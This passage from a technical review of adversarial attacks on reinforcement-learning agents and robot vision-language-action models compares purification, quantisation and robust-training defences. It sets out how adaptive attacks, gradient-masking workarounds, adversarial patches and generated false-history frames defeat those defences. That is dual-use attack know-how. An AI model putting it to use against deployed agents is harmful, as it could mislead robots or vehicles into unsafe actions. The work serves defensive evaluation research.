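| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.0 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 28.8 |
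| DP-DQN-F | 18.6 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 28.9 |

At 1/255, the trained defences have a small lead in Pong. At 15/255, they lose nearly every point there, while DP-DQN-O still scores 19.3.

Freeway scores are best judged against a baseline of about 21, which Sun and Zheng explain is what an agent scores by always moving forward, whatever it sees. WocaR scores 21.6 at 15/255, the largest budget, because it behaves this way, which is why it appears to do better there than at 3/255. RADIAL's identical score probably has the same cause. SA-DQN's 9.5 at 3/255 is below this baseline. At 15/255, DP-DQN-O leads RADIAL by about 7 points, where the useful range above the baseline is 13 points.

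The small-budget results depend heavily on which trained defence is compared with DP-DQN. RADIAL beats both versions of DP-DQN in both games at 1/255 and 3/255, but its results appear only in the paper's appendix. Sun and Zheng used finished networks from RADIAL's original developers, but trained SA-DQN and WocaR themselves with default settings. RADIAL scored higher in their tests than in the WocaR paper, and they suggest that using the finished networks may be the reason. More careful training might therefore have improved SA-DQN and WocaR as well.

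The large-budget results have a different problem, because the trained defences were trained for a budget of 1/255 and tested at one 15 times as large. DP-DQN's policy was also trained at 1/255, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and it shows a real advantage of purification when the defender does not know how strong an attack will be. But Sun and Zheng adjusted the purifier to the test, using 10 denoising steps for DP-DQN-O at the two smaller budgets and 30 at the largest. For DP-DQN-F in Pong, they chose the added noise, the number of steps and the sampler separately for each attack and budget, which a defender could not do in practice.

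This matters less for DP-DQN-O, because Sun and Zheng found that extra denoising steps did not lower its return. It could presumably always use 30 steps, though it would run more slowly. They report no similar result for DP-DQN-F's noise settings.

A stricter test would include a defence trained for 15/255. Such training might fail because interval bounds become loose at large budgets, but a defence trained by raising the budget in stages would still be a more suitable comparison. The evidence so far shows only that purification scores higher than robust training for a different budget from the one tested.

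Each score is a mean over ten episodes, and the standard deviations measure variation across episodes, not across training runs.

A later paper by an overlapping group, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, reports similar Freeway scores for DP-DQN, such as 29.0 under PA-AD at 15/255. This is not an independent replication. Its three scores at 1/255 exactly match those of DP-DQN-F in the earlier paper, including the standard deviations, so they probably come from the same runs. The later paper adds that PA-AD at 15/255 changed the agent's action on 10.3% of steps. The high score therefore partly reflects how well a Freeway agent can recover from occasional mistakes. The same error rate could be fatal in a task where mistakes are harder to recover from, such as crossing a narrow bridge.

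Sun and Zheng also tested the trained defences on their continuous grid. Under PA-AD at a budget of 0.1, BP-DQN, which uses a belief set, scored 171.9, while SA-DQN scored −97.5 and WocaR and RADIAL both scored −100, meaning that they wandered for all 100 steps. But these three agents had barely learned the task. Without an attack, SA-DQN scored 20.8, WocaR −63 and RADIAL −100, compared with 156.5 for an undefended DQN. Sun and Zheng suspect that loose interval bounds and the mismatch between training and testing caused the poor results. A fairer test would adjust the trained defences until they could find the gold before attacking them.

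### Newer tests and camera-based robots

Recent work mostly tests one kind of defence at a time. Ahmed deliberately passed observations to the policy unprocessed and compared only training methods under attack. The closest thing to an input transformation in that study is a vote over noisy copies of each observation, which reduced the path-finding policies' clean success rate to about 65%.

Attacks now commonly target camera-based robot policies. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. The ones described here learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, so their results are only indirect evidence about the agents above. The attacks on them also fall outside the ε-ball.

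*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on such a model, OpenVLA-OFT, with adversarial patches, small images that can change the pixels they cover by any amount. With patches in both camera views, the model completed 22.2% of episodes in one set of simulated tasks and 10.0% in a set of longer tasks. Adversarial fine-tuning of its image encoder raised these rates to 96.2% and 85.2%. When the attacker optimised new patches against the fine-tuned model, the rates fell to 85.4% and 43.8%. Each figure comes from 500 episodes.

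Input transformations rarely restored correct behaviour in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which tested JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction and added Gaussian noise on two similar models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST. The strongest compression and a colour depth of 3 helped most, mainly on OpenVLA, while Gaussian noise made almost no difference.

These two results do not show that training is the better defence, because nobody tested the fine-tuned models against the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which uses a diffusion model to make unrestricted changes. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) directly compares a noise-tolerant training method with a policy that first corrects its images, using Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. However, the distortion in the images comes from a lens rather than an attack, and these policies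 also learn by imitation.

As with the Atari agents trained for 1/255, a fine-tuned model can score well under one attack and fail under another that it was not trained against. On the older OpenVLA model, the patch-trained defence reached 60.4% success against the kind of patch used in training, but only 2.8% against a patch designed to disrupt the model's attention. Another training method, SARF, reached 74.6% and 73.0% against the same two attacks.

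## Whether the defences hold against an attacker who knows them

A defended agent may keep its return under attack because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or because one exists but the attack didn't find it. Most attacks search by following a gradient, which measures how the policy's output changes with each input. Gradient masking occurs when this gradient is useless to the attacker but harmful perturbations still exist, so the agent only appears robust.

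Suppose the corridor cart, with its gain of 4, rounds every reading to the nearest multiple of 0.2. Its true offset is 0.42, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 wants it to oversteer. The policy receives 0.4, and a slightly higher reading still rounds to 0.4, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack leaves the reading unchanged. But a reading of 0.52 rounds to 0.6 and changes the action by 0.8, twice the change the attacker could cause without rounding. Random guesses within the budget cross the boundary at 0.5 one time in ten, so 20 guesses have an 88% chance of finding a perturbation that the gradient attack missed. The straight-through gradient also gives the right direction immediately, but only an attacker who knows about the rounding would know to use it.

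Researchers test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. For input transformations, they usually compare a grey-box attacker, who knows the policy but not the transformation, with a white-box attacker, who knows both.

### Why image classification came to distrust input transformations

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers that had been accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others were random, so the gradient differed on every run, or used such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues substituted approximate gradients,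 averaged over the randomness or reformulated the problem, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

Several of the broken defences closely resemble defences used in reinforcement learning. Thermometer encoding splits each pixel's brightness into discrete levels. With perturbations limited to about 8/255, the classifier kept 50% accuracy under the designers' own attack, but the new attack reduced this to 0%. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression also failed. Accuracy with PixelDefend, which purifies images with a generative model, fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

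Adversarial training was one of the two defences that held up. A classifier trained on images altered by PGD kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. Adding an input transformation, thermometer encoding, to adversarial training gave worse results than adversarial training alone. The combined defence had a claimed accuracy of 80% but scored 30% under the new attack. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the classifier never learned to resist a strong one. The gains from adding codebooks to a smoothness penalty need checking for the same problem.

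By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, but the tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

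They also found that many attacks optimised the wrong objective, so even a perfect search could fail. Action Diff has this problem because its objective doesn't account for whether a changed action does any harm.

### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Diffusion purifiers are hard to test because an exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step, and storing all the steps takes a lot of memory. The original tests of DiffPure approximated the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead calculated gradients through a shortened version of the denoising process. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 74.4% to 46.8%. The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%.

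The choice of attack can also make a standard benchmark favour one family of defences. AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, is the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, and DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy against it. Its accuracy fell to 46.8% against PGD that averaged over the purifier's randomness.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, obtained exact gradients by recomputing the intermediate steps instead of storing them all. A DiffPure-type purifier whose accuracy was originally reported as 70.6% scored 45.7% when they purified each attacked image once and 42.8% when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications. These results are close to Lee and Kim's figure, although the two groups calculated the gradient differently. Purification provides some robustness, unlike the transformations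 whose accuracy fell to zero in 2018, but much less than the first tests suggested.

DP-DQN also relies on diffusion purification, so its high scores in Pong and Freeway could fall in a similar way.

### Purification and adversarial training in 2026

In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add much more noise than DiffPure does and steer the reconstruction back towards the input. They keep it from getting too close, because a perfect match would also restore the perturbation. They report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, and call this a record among both purification and adversarial training methods.

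The best adversarially trained classifier in their comparison scores 39.11%, but stronger ones exist. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four at the same budget, with accuracies under AutoAttack ranging from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for a much larger Swin-L. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives an average of 46.69% for the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on the public RobustBench leaderboard.

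Network size explains part of the gap. NADD protects a ResNet-50, and its score differs from the trained ResNet-101's by two percentage points, which is within sampling error because Nguyen and colleagues attacked only 512 images. NADD might also do better with a larger classifier, but the best trained models are currently far ahead.

The CIFAR-10 results allow a comparison with the same classifier architecture, and there the winner depends on the attack:

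| Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | NADD | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 71.1% | 61.0–63.4% |
| PGD averaged over randomness | 59.5% | 65.0–66.0% |

Each defence should be judged by its worst result, which is 59.5% for NADD and 63.4% for the best trained classifier. NADD scores 85.2% against an attack that approximates the purifier's gradient, so its measured robustness varies by 26 points depending only on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might exploit the noise and correction steps, but leave this to future research.

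### Grey-box and white-box results for simulated robots

Luu, Kang and colleagues tested their transformations in both settings. Their white-box attackers could calculate gradients through the transformation, and the learned attacker, PA-AD, trained against the complete defended agent. PA-AD gave the following returns:

| Mean return under PA-AD | No defence | Rounding, grey-box | Rounding, white-box | K-means, grey-box | K-means, white-box | Autoencoder, grey-box | Autoencoder, white-box |
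|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −962 | 899 | 719 | 4,569 | 4,103 | 1,384 | −154 |
| Hopper | 1,028 | 1,774 | 1,521 | 2,997 | 2,634 | 1,499 | 1,176 |
| Walker2d | 1,782 | 5,968 | 4,019 | 5,211 | 5,193 | 3,280 | 3,011 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 188 | 789 | 223 | 703 | 597 | 489 | 248 |
| Reacher | −21.4 | −17.3 | −19.9 | −14.1 | −14.9 | −14.9 | −15.9 |

The autoencoder lost about two-thirds of its gain on Ant and Hopper and 80% on the pendulum. Such losses are to be expected, because the denoiser is itself a neural network whose gradients an attacker can use. But the autoencoder kept more than 80% of its gain on Walker2d and Reacher. The variational version did worse on the pendulum, scoring 121, below the undefended agent's 188.

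Rounding kept about half its gain on Walker2d and almost none on the pendulum. On Ant it lost little, but its gain was small to begin with.

K-means kept between 79% and 99% of its gain in every environment. Luu, Kang and colleagues say quantisation works well because it is non-differentiable, which makes it "more resilient to white-box attacks". Experience with image classifiers makes this explanation concerning, because removing the gradient doesn't remove the harmful perturbations.

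### How far to trust the K-means result

Results against PA-AD, the learned attacker, are the best evidence that the protection is real. Information about the quantiser made PA-AD more damaging in all five environments, so the attacker could use it. The defended Ant agent still scored 4,103, compared with −962 for the undefended one.

The gradient attacks are less reassuring:

| K-means agent, mean return | Action Diff, grey-box | Action Diff, white-box | Min Q, grey-box | Min Q, white-box | Robust Sarsa, grey-box | Robust Sarsa, white-box |
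|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,667 | 4,699 | 4,595 | 4,456 | 4,485 | 4,379 |
| Hopper | 3,177 | 2,947 | 3,188 | 2,706 | 2,500 | 2,369 |
| Walker2d | 5,400 | 5,560 | 5,333 | 4,823 | 5,225 | 5,370 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 738 | 820 | 814 | 744 | 797 | 621 |
| Reacher | −19.0 | −15.8 | −18.6 | −16.3 | −13.0 | −15.2 |

In 6 of the 15 comparisons, the white-box attack did no more damage than the grey-box one. Most of these differences are within the spread between runs, but the Action Diff result on Reacher is not. A white-box attacker can always ignore its extra information, so a competent one should never do worse.

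Athalye and colleagues list a closely related pattern, in which attackers with less information do better, among five warning signs of gradient masking. The other four are that single-step attacks beat iterative ones, that random search finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss, that allowing larger perturbations doesn't help the attacker, and that even allowing perturbations of any size doesn't guarantee success. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still depend on masking.

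The suspicion of masking here is an interpretation of the published tables and formulas, not a finding by Luu, Kang and colleagues. The formula for Action Diff suggests a specific cause. The white-box version looks for a false observation $\hat{s}$ that maximises

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|T(s))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|T(\hat{s}))\big)$$

If $\hat{s}$ has the same nearest centroid as $s$, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its slope is also zero, even with a straight-through gradient, so a search that starts inside that centroid's cell can't leave it. The grey-box version doesn't get stuck because it compares the policy's responses to unquantised observations. This would explain why the white-box version of Action Diff did no better in four of the five environments. Getting stuck doesn't prove that the defence is weak, though, because large cells also absorb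 more perturbations.

The straight-through gradient may also be a poor approximation for K-means. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that attacks which treat a transformation as leaving its input unchanged work well against mild filters and JPEG compression, but much less well against diffusion purifiers, which substantially alter even clean images. Rounding with bins 0.05 wide moves a reading by at most 0.025, so treating the reading as unchanged is reasonable. With K-means, however, all 111 of Ant's readings can change at once when an observation crosses into another cell.

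Luu, Kang and colleagues also ran a short search, with ten gradient steps and a step size of 0.1. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. On Reacher, where the budget is 1.0, ten steps that each moved a reading by 0.1 would reach that limit only if they all went in the same direction.

Even the learned attacker is a weaker test than it first appears. Luu, Kang and colleagues trained it with PPO, and it could have missed a weakness that a SAC-trained attacker would find, as happened with Nakanishi and colleagues' smoothness-trained Walker2d agent. Masking could also weaken the attack, because the final step of Sun and colleagues' original PA-AD uses gradients to find the false observation. Luu, Kang and colleagues describe a network that outputs the false observation directly, which would avoid this problem, but they also say they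 followed the original set-up.

A quantiser allows a much more decisive test because the policy can receive only a limited set of inputs. On Hopper, rounding with bins 0.15 wide leaves at most two values per reading at a budget of 0.075. Eleven readings therefore give at most $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ inputs per step, few enough to try them all. For K-means, a tester could find which centroids the attacker can reach from each state and run the policy on each. A learned attacker could then choose among these inputs over a whole episode without using gradients.

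Until someone runs such a test, 4,103 is best treated as an upper estimate of the K-means agent's worst-case return on Ant. It is still the most promising white-box result among the transformations compared here, and masking probably doesn't account for all of the protection.

### Robust training against learned attackers

A robustly trained policy has no separate input transformation to hide, so the grey-box and white-box settings are the same. An adaptive attacker trains an attack against that exact policy, and many policies that withstood the early gradient attacks have failed against attacks trained this way.

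The first tests of the smoothness penalty, in 2020, came before SA-RL and PA-AD, the learned attacks that plan over a whole episode. The comparison by Luu, Kang and colleagues shows how much difference such planning can make:

| Mean return | SAC-SA, Action Diff | SAC-SA, PA-AD | PA-ATLA, Action Diff | PA-ATLA, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,357 | 1,021 | 5,328 | 2,986 |
| Hopper | 3,394 | 2,504 | 3,145 | 2,521 |
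| Walker2d | 5,502 | 4,505 | 4,024 | 2,248 |

On Ant, SAC-SA lost 77% of its Action Diff return when the attacker could plan. PA-ATLA lost 44% on both Ant and Walker2d, even though it had trained against PA-AD-type attackers. It could still lose this much because its training attackers learned to exploit earlier versions of the policy, while the test attacker learned to exploit the finished one. The white-box K-means agent lost between 7% and 13% when the attack changed from Action Diff to PA-AD. Either its protection is more consistent, or both attacks work poorly against the quantiser.

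These failures can occur without gradient masking. Even when a smooth policy gives the attacker an accurate gradient for changing the current action, the attack can miss the sequence of small errors that makes a robot fall. Improving the search would not help, because the attack optimizes the wrong objective.

But training can also cause masking, because a network may learn gradients that point the wrong way. In Ahmed's path-finding results, the single-step attack did far more damage to the undefended team than the ten-step attack, which is one of the five warning signs. A defence can't have caused this, since that team had none, but the ten-step results are still a poor measure of how robust the trained teams are.

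Robust training therefore has the better record in image classification, but in reinforcement learning neither family can rely on its early scores.

### What a convincing test would include

The same test can serve both families if it covers the following points:

1. Give the attacker everything except the outcome of future random draws. This includes the policy, the codebook or denoiser and, for an agent that tracks possible states, its current belief set.
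2. Run each attack both through the transformation and as if the transformation were absent, and keep the lower return. If the better-informed attack does worse, improve it before drawing conclusions.
3. Include a search that uses no gradients. For a quantiser with few reachable outputs, try them all.
4. Increase the number of search steps and restarts until the damage stops growing. *ADBM* (2024), which re-tested DiffPure, did this for both the number of steps and the number of random samples per step.
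5. Increase the budget until the defence fails. An attacker who can report anything could send the same observation at every step, so the agent's return should fall at least as low as it does when its input never changes. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak.
6. Train new attackers on the finished agent, with rewards that cover the whole episode. Use more than one learning algorithm to train them.
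7. If the defence is random, repeat each evaluation often enough that one lucky or unlucky purification doesn't decide the result.
8. Find the most damaging attack for each trained agent before averaging over agents. Suppose one attack leaves two agents with returns of 1,000 and 5,000, and another leaves them with 5,000 and 1,000. Each attack averages 3,000, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each agent holds both to 1,000.
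9. Publish the trained agents and the code along with the clean and attacked returns, so that other researchers can try attacks the designers did not think of.

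## Whether the defences hold when the attack changes what the scene shows

Even an attacker who knows everything about a defence must stay within the ε-ball, and this limit helps the defender a great deal when the agent observes images. In Pong, making the ball appear slightly further left means turning background pixels into ball pixels, which requires changing their brightness by far more than the 15 levels that even a large budget allows. Within the budget, the attacker can only add faint noise of a kind the game never produces.

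Sun and Zheng call a frame invalid if no sequence of actions could lead to it, and they argue that bounded pixel noise nearly always produces invalid frames. This helps explain why purification does so well on Atari games. The valid frame closest to the altered one is still the original, so a generative model trained on clean frames can recover it. Purification loses this advantage when an attacker substitutes a different realistic frame.

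### What makes a false observation convincing

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* gives formal definitions of this idea. Let $P(\hat{s})$ be the frame closest to the observation $\hat{s}$ among all the frames the environment can produce.

- An observation is realistic if it is very close to $P(\hat{s})$.
- It is history-aligned if $P(\hat{s})$ could have followed the agent's last few observations.
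- A run of observations is faithful if it stays close to the true frames.

An attack changes the content of the scene if $P(\hat{s}) \ne s$. A perfect purifier would return $P(\hat{s})$, so it would remove pixel noise completely. But if the attack has changed the content, a better purifier returns the wrong frame more reliably. The definition includes changes that do not affect the agent's decision, such as a missing cloud.

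A false position reading is usually also a valid one, so an attacker can change the reported position without leaving the ε-ball, as in the example of the cart and the post.

### Rotated and shifted frames

Purification can still work against attacks that leave the ε-ball. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz rotated Atari frames by a few degrees, shifted them by one or two pixels, blurred them, or changed their brightness, perspective or compression. None of these changes requires knowledge of the policy. In Pong and BankHeist, every change except blurring lowered the scores of undefended, SA-DQN and RADIAL agents by at least 88% of the gap between their clean score and the lowest possible one. In BankHeist, blurring barely lowered SA-DQN's score but lowered the undefended agent's by 98% of that gap. Nearly every agent collapses at these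 fixed settings, so Korkmaz's finding that robust training makes agents more fragile comes mainly from varying the strength of each change.

Rotating or shifting a Pong frame leaves the ball in the same place relative to the paddles, so a denoiser can still recover the scene. In tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues on frames rotated by one degree, an undefended agent scored −20 and SA-DQN scored −18, while the diffusion denoiser DMBP, trained only on clean frames, scored 14.6. With a rotation of three degrees, DMBP scored 20 after they fine-tuned it on randomly rotated and shifted frames, which requires the defender to know what kind of change to expect.

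### False histories

Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues (2022), in *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, proposed attacks that are also consistent with the agent's own movements. In their grid example, an agent heads for a goal and has to avoid lava. An attacker who makes the smallest possible change alters a single observation, so the agent seems to jump to a cell that its last move could not have taken it to. Their "illusionary" attacker instead shifts the reported position consistently, so that every reported step is possible, and the agent walks into the lava.

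Having to keep the reported observations consistent also restricts the attacker. In a version with two possible starting cells, the attacker cannot lure an agent that starts in one of them without reporting an impossible step, so it does not attack in those episodes.

A false history is particularly dangerous for an agent that tracks a belief set, because the set is certain to contain the true state only if every report lies within the assumed budget. Suppose the cart is 0.03 to the right of the post and the assumed budget is 0.05, but the attacker reports −0.20. The belief set then contains only positions between −0.25 and −0.15, all on the wrong side of the post, so the cart swerves left under the maximin rule. If earlier observations rule out all these positions, the belief set is empty, and the agent built by Venkatesh and colleagues then treats the report as true. An empty set proves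 that one of the agent's assumptions is wrong, so treating it as an alarm would be safer, although a history-aligned attack never sets off that alarm.

### The SHIFT study

Sun, Liu and colleagues say that illusionary attacks do not scale to images. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model trained on clean play to generate whole replacement frames, and steers it towards frames that make the agent act badly. The attacker sees the true state and knows both the policy and the defence.

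SHIFT has two variants. The true-history variant (SHIFT-O) generates each frame from what has really happened. If a car is approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on it, SHIFT-O might remove the pedestrian and leave everything else in place. The false-history variant (SHIFT-I) continues from the frames the agent has already seen, so it might show the car already past the crossing.

The table gives mean scores over ten runs with the attacker altering every frame. Doom is a first-person shooter, and AirSim is a driving simulator.

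| Agent | Pong, true history | Pong, false history | Freeway, true history | Freeway, false history | Doom, true history | Doom, false history | AirSim, true history | AirSim, false history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | −354 | −318 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | −375 | −337 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | −300 | −310 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
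| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | −335 | −336 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | −116 | −303 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | −185 | −302 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Without an attack, the undefended DQN scores 21.0 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway, 75.4 in Doom and 40.3 in AirSim. Under attack, no defended agent comes close to these scores. In Pong, Doom and AirSim, every defended agent scores about as badly as the undefended one under the false-history variant.

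The two diffusion defences, DP-DQN and DMBP, do better against the true-history variant. In AirSim they keep about half of the undefended agent's clean score. They also lead in Doom, but with standard deviations of 173 and 232, so the size of that lead is very uncertain. One plausible reason for DMBP's advantage is that it uses the recent history, and a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames does not fit that history when it is true, as it is in this variant but not in the false-history one.

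In a separate test with a PPO agent in Pong, the content of the frame made a large difference. With DMBP as its defence, the agent scored 20.8 under a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 but −12.3 under the true-history variant.

The trained defences may look worse in AirSim than they should, because the results table gives a clean score only for the undefended agent. SA-DQN scored 5.4 when the attacker altered every frame and only 6.7 when it altered a quarter of them, so SA-DQN may never have learned to drive well.

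When the true-history attacker attacks only a quarter of the steps, the agent sees the real frame on the rest, and DMBP's Doom score recovers to 65.4. The false-history attacker still generates false frames on the other steps but stops steering them, so the agent never sees a real frame, and DMBP scores −256. This is indirect evidence that even occasional true observations help, although the two variants also differ in other ways.

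SHIFT probably doesn't find the most damaging frames possible. In Freeway, the false-history variant reduced DMBP's score to 14.6 when it steered a quarter of the frames, but only to 19.2 when it steered all of them. An attacker allowed to steer every frame can choose to steer fewer, so an optimal attacker with that freedom would reduce the score to 14.6 or lower.

The evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect is also weaker than it looks. Its frames have a lower reconstruction error than those of any other attack tested, but Sun, Liu and colleagues measure this with the same kind of autoencoder that SHIFT uses to make its frames realistic. A detector trained to recognise ordinary diffusion images caught over 95% of them but at most 5% of SHIFT's frames. A defender who trained a detector on SHIFT's frames might catch many more.

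### Why the ranking reverses in Freeway

The Freeway scores suggest that robust training works better against false histories. SA-DQN scores 19.4 under both the true-history and false-history variants, while DP-DQN falls from 21.8 under the first to 10.6 under the second.

However, an agent that always moves forward scores about 21 in Freeway, and no attack on its observations can lower that score.

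SA-DQN and WocaR both appear to behave like this agent. SA-DQN scores 19.4 and WocaR 20.2 under both variants, although the scenes they are shown differ greatly. The other four agents' scores change by between 2.8 and 11.2 points. When the false-history attacker steers only a quarter of the frames, SA-DQN and WocaR still score 19.6 and 20.8.

The agents do use real frames, since they score 27.6 and 26.8 when the true-history attacker lets three-quarters of the frames through. Under a full attack, though, their scores are what one would expect if they mostly moved forward. Measuring the share of steps on which each agent moves forward would settle whether they do, ideally alongside the score of an always-forward agent in the same tests.

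The reversal is therefore poor evidence that the trained policies are robust. It is better evidence that purification can be harmful, since DP-DQN scores about ten points less than an agent that ignores its observations and always moves forward. Even under the true-history variant, DP-DQN's 21.8 is barely above that agent's score. The trained policies have no such advantage in Pong, where the agent has to see the ball to return it.

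How often an attack changes the agent's action does not explain how much it lowers the score. Rotating the Freeway frames by one degree changed DP-DQN's action on 26.9% of steps and left it with a score of 27.2. The true-history variant changed the action on fewer steps, 22.8%, but reduced the score to 21.8. The false-history variant changed the action on 51.4% of steps.

### What processing and training cannot recover

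If the attacker makes two different situations produce exactly the same observations, everything computed from those observations is also the same. In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, any filter $T$ satisfies

$$I(s;\, T(\hat{s})) \le I(s;\, \hat{s})$$

A denoiser can draw on what it learned from clean data, but that tells it only what is usually there.

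Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing 2% of the time, and an attacker always removes the pedestrian from the image. Driving on is worth 10 if the crossing is empty and −1,000 if it is not, while stopping is worth 5 either way. A car that sees clearly drives on 98% of the time and earns 9.9 on average. Under attack, the crossing always looks empty, and the car has two options:

$$\text{drive on: } 0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = -10.2, \qquad \text{stop: } 5$$

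The original policy drives on even with a purifier in front of it, because the attacked image shows an ordinary empty crossing. Training under this attack can teach the car to stop at every crossing, which is much better, but no policy that relies only on this camera can earn a reward above 5. Stopping at every crossing also lowers the car's reward when there is no attack.

A smoothness penalty would not help here. To cover this attack, the set of neighbouring observations would have to include the same crossing with and without the pedestrian. The penalty would then penalise the car for acting differently in the two cases, even though it should.

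Robust training has more accurate information to use when an attack, such as a printed patch, hides or distorts only part of the scene. Zhang and colleagues trained robot policies against adversarial patches. In physical trials with a robot arm, they raised the average success rate under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8% by transferring a defence learned on other tasks, without adversarial training on the task itself.

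### A second sensor and a trusted reading

A sensor the attacker cannot reach can restore the missing information. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this realism feedback and give the example of a rescue robot whose cameras can be attacked but whose internal accelerometers cannot. In one of their grids, the attacker moves two landmarks to send the agent to the wrong place but cannot move the walls. The agent could detect that the distance between landmarks and walls has changed and steer by the walls instead, provided its policy checks for such inconsistencies.

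Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, built a similar check for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, though it would also work with reinforcement learning. Seven kinds of adversarial patch each reduced one of their models, OpenVLA, to a success rate of 10% or less. Many such patches make the model see a second arm or lose sight of the real one. The defence uses the robot's joint sensors, which the patch cannot affect:

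1. Calculate where the arm should appear in the image from the joint readings, the arm's shape and the camera's position.
2. Measure how strongly the model's visual features in each region of the image resemble the robot, and turn the results into weights $w_k$ that add up to 1.
3. Compute the mismatch $D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k d_k^2}$, where $d_k$ is the distance from region $k$ to the nearest region where the arm should be.
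4. If $D$ is above a threshold, hide the regions that contribute most to it until it falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a set limit.

If all the weight lies on the real arm, $D$ is zero. If a phantom arm ten regions away attracts 10% of the weight, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 10^2}$, or about 3.2. Wang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, one that preserved the arm's normal features and one that kept $D$ low. Both disrupted the robot's task less than the original attacks did, because avoiding detection restricted what the patch could do.

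The check covers only the robot itself. A patch or a generated frame that removes a cup from the table leaves the arm where it should be, so $D$ stays low. A similar check on a car could compare the camera with the wheel sensors. It might expose a false history in which the car has already passed the crossing, but it would not reveal that a pedestrian had been removed from the image. To catch that, the car needs a second sensor that can detect people, such as radar, and the attacker must not control both sensors.

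Sun, Liu and colleagues point out that a single true state is enough to expose a false history if that state arrives before the harm is done. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with one trusted position reading per second can cover 10 metres between readings while acting on a false history, which may take it past the crossing. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) raises the same problem for robots, since removing a patch may not be enough if the robot has already reached a state from which it is unlikely to recover. To measure this, the study restores saved simulator states, removes the patch and compares the robot's recovery with its recovery from similar disturbances that no attacker designed.

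## What can be proved about each defence

A test can only overestimate how well an agent would do against the strongest attack. A certificate is a proved lower bound on return, or a proof that the agent's action cannot change, for every attack within a stated budget. The true worst-case return lies between the certified bound and the lowest return that any attack has produced, so a wide gap means that either the proof or the attack is weak.

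### Certifying one action at a time

The interval bounds that RADIAL uses in training can also certify an action. If $a^*$ is the agent's top action on observation $s$, no attack within the budget can change it as long as

$$\underline{Q}(s,a^*,\varepsilon) > \overline{Q}(s,a,\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

where $\underline{Q}$ and $\overline{Q}$ are the lower and upper limits on the network's output over the ε-ball. The tiny network used earlier to explain these bounds passes this check at a budget of 0.05 and fails it at 0.12.

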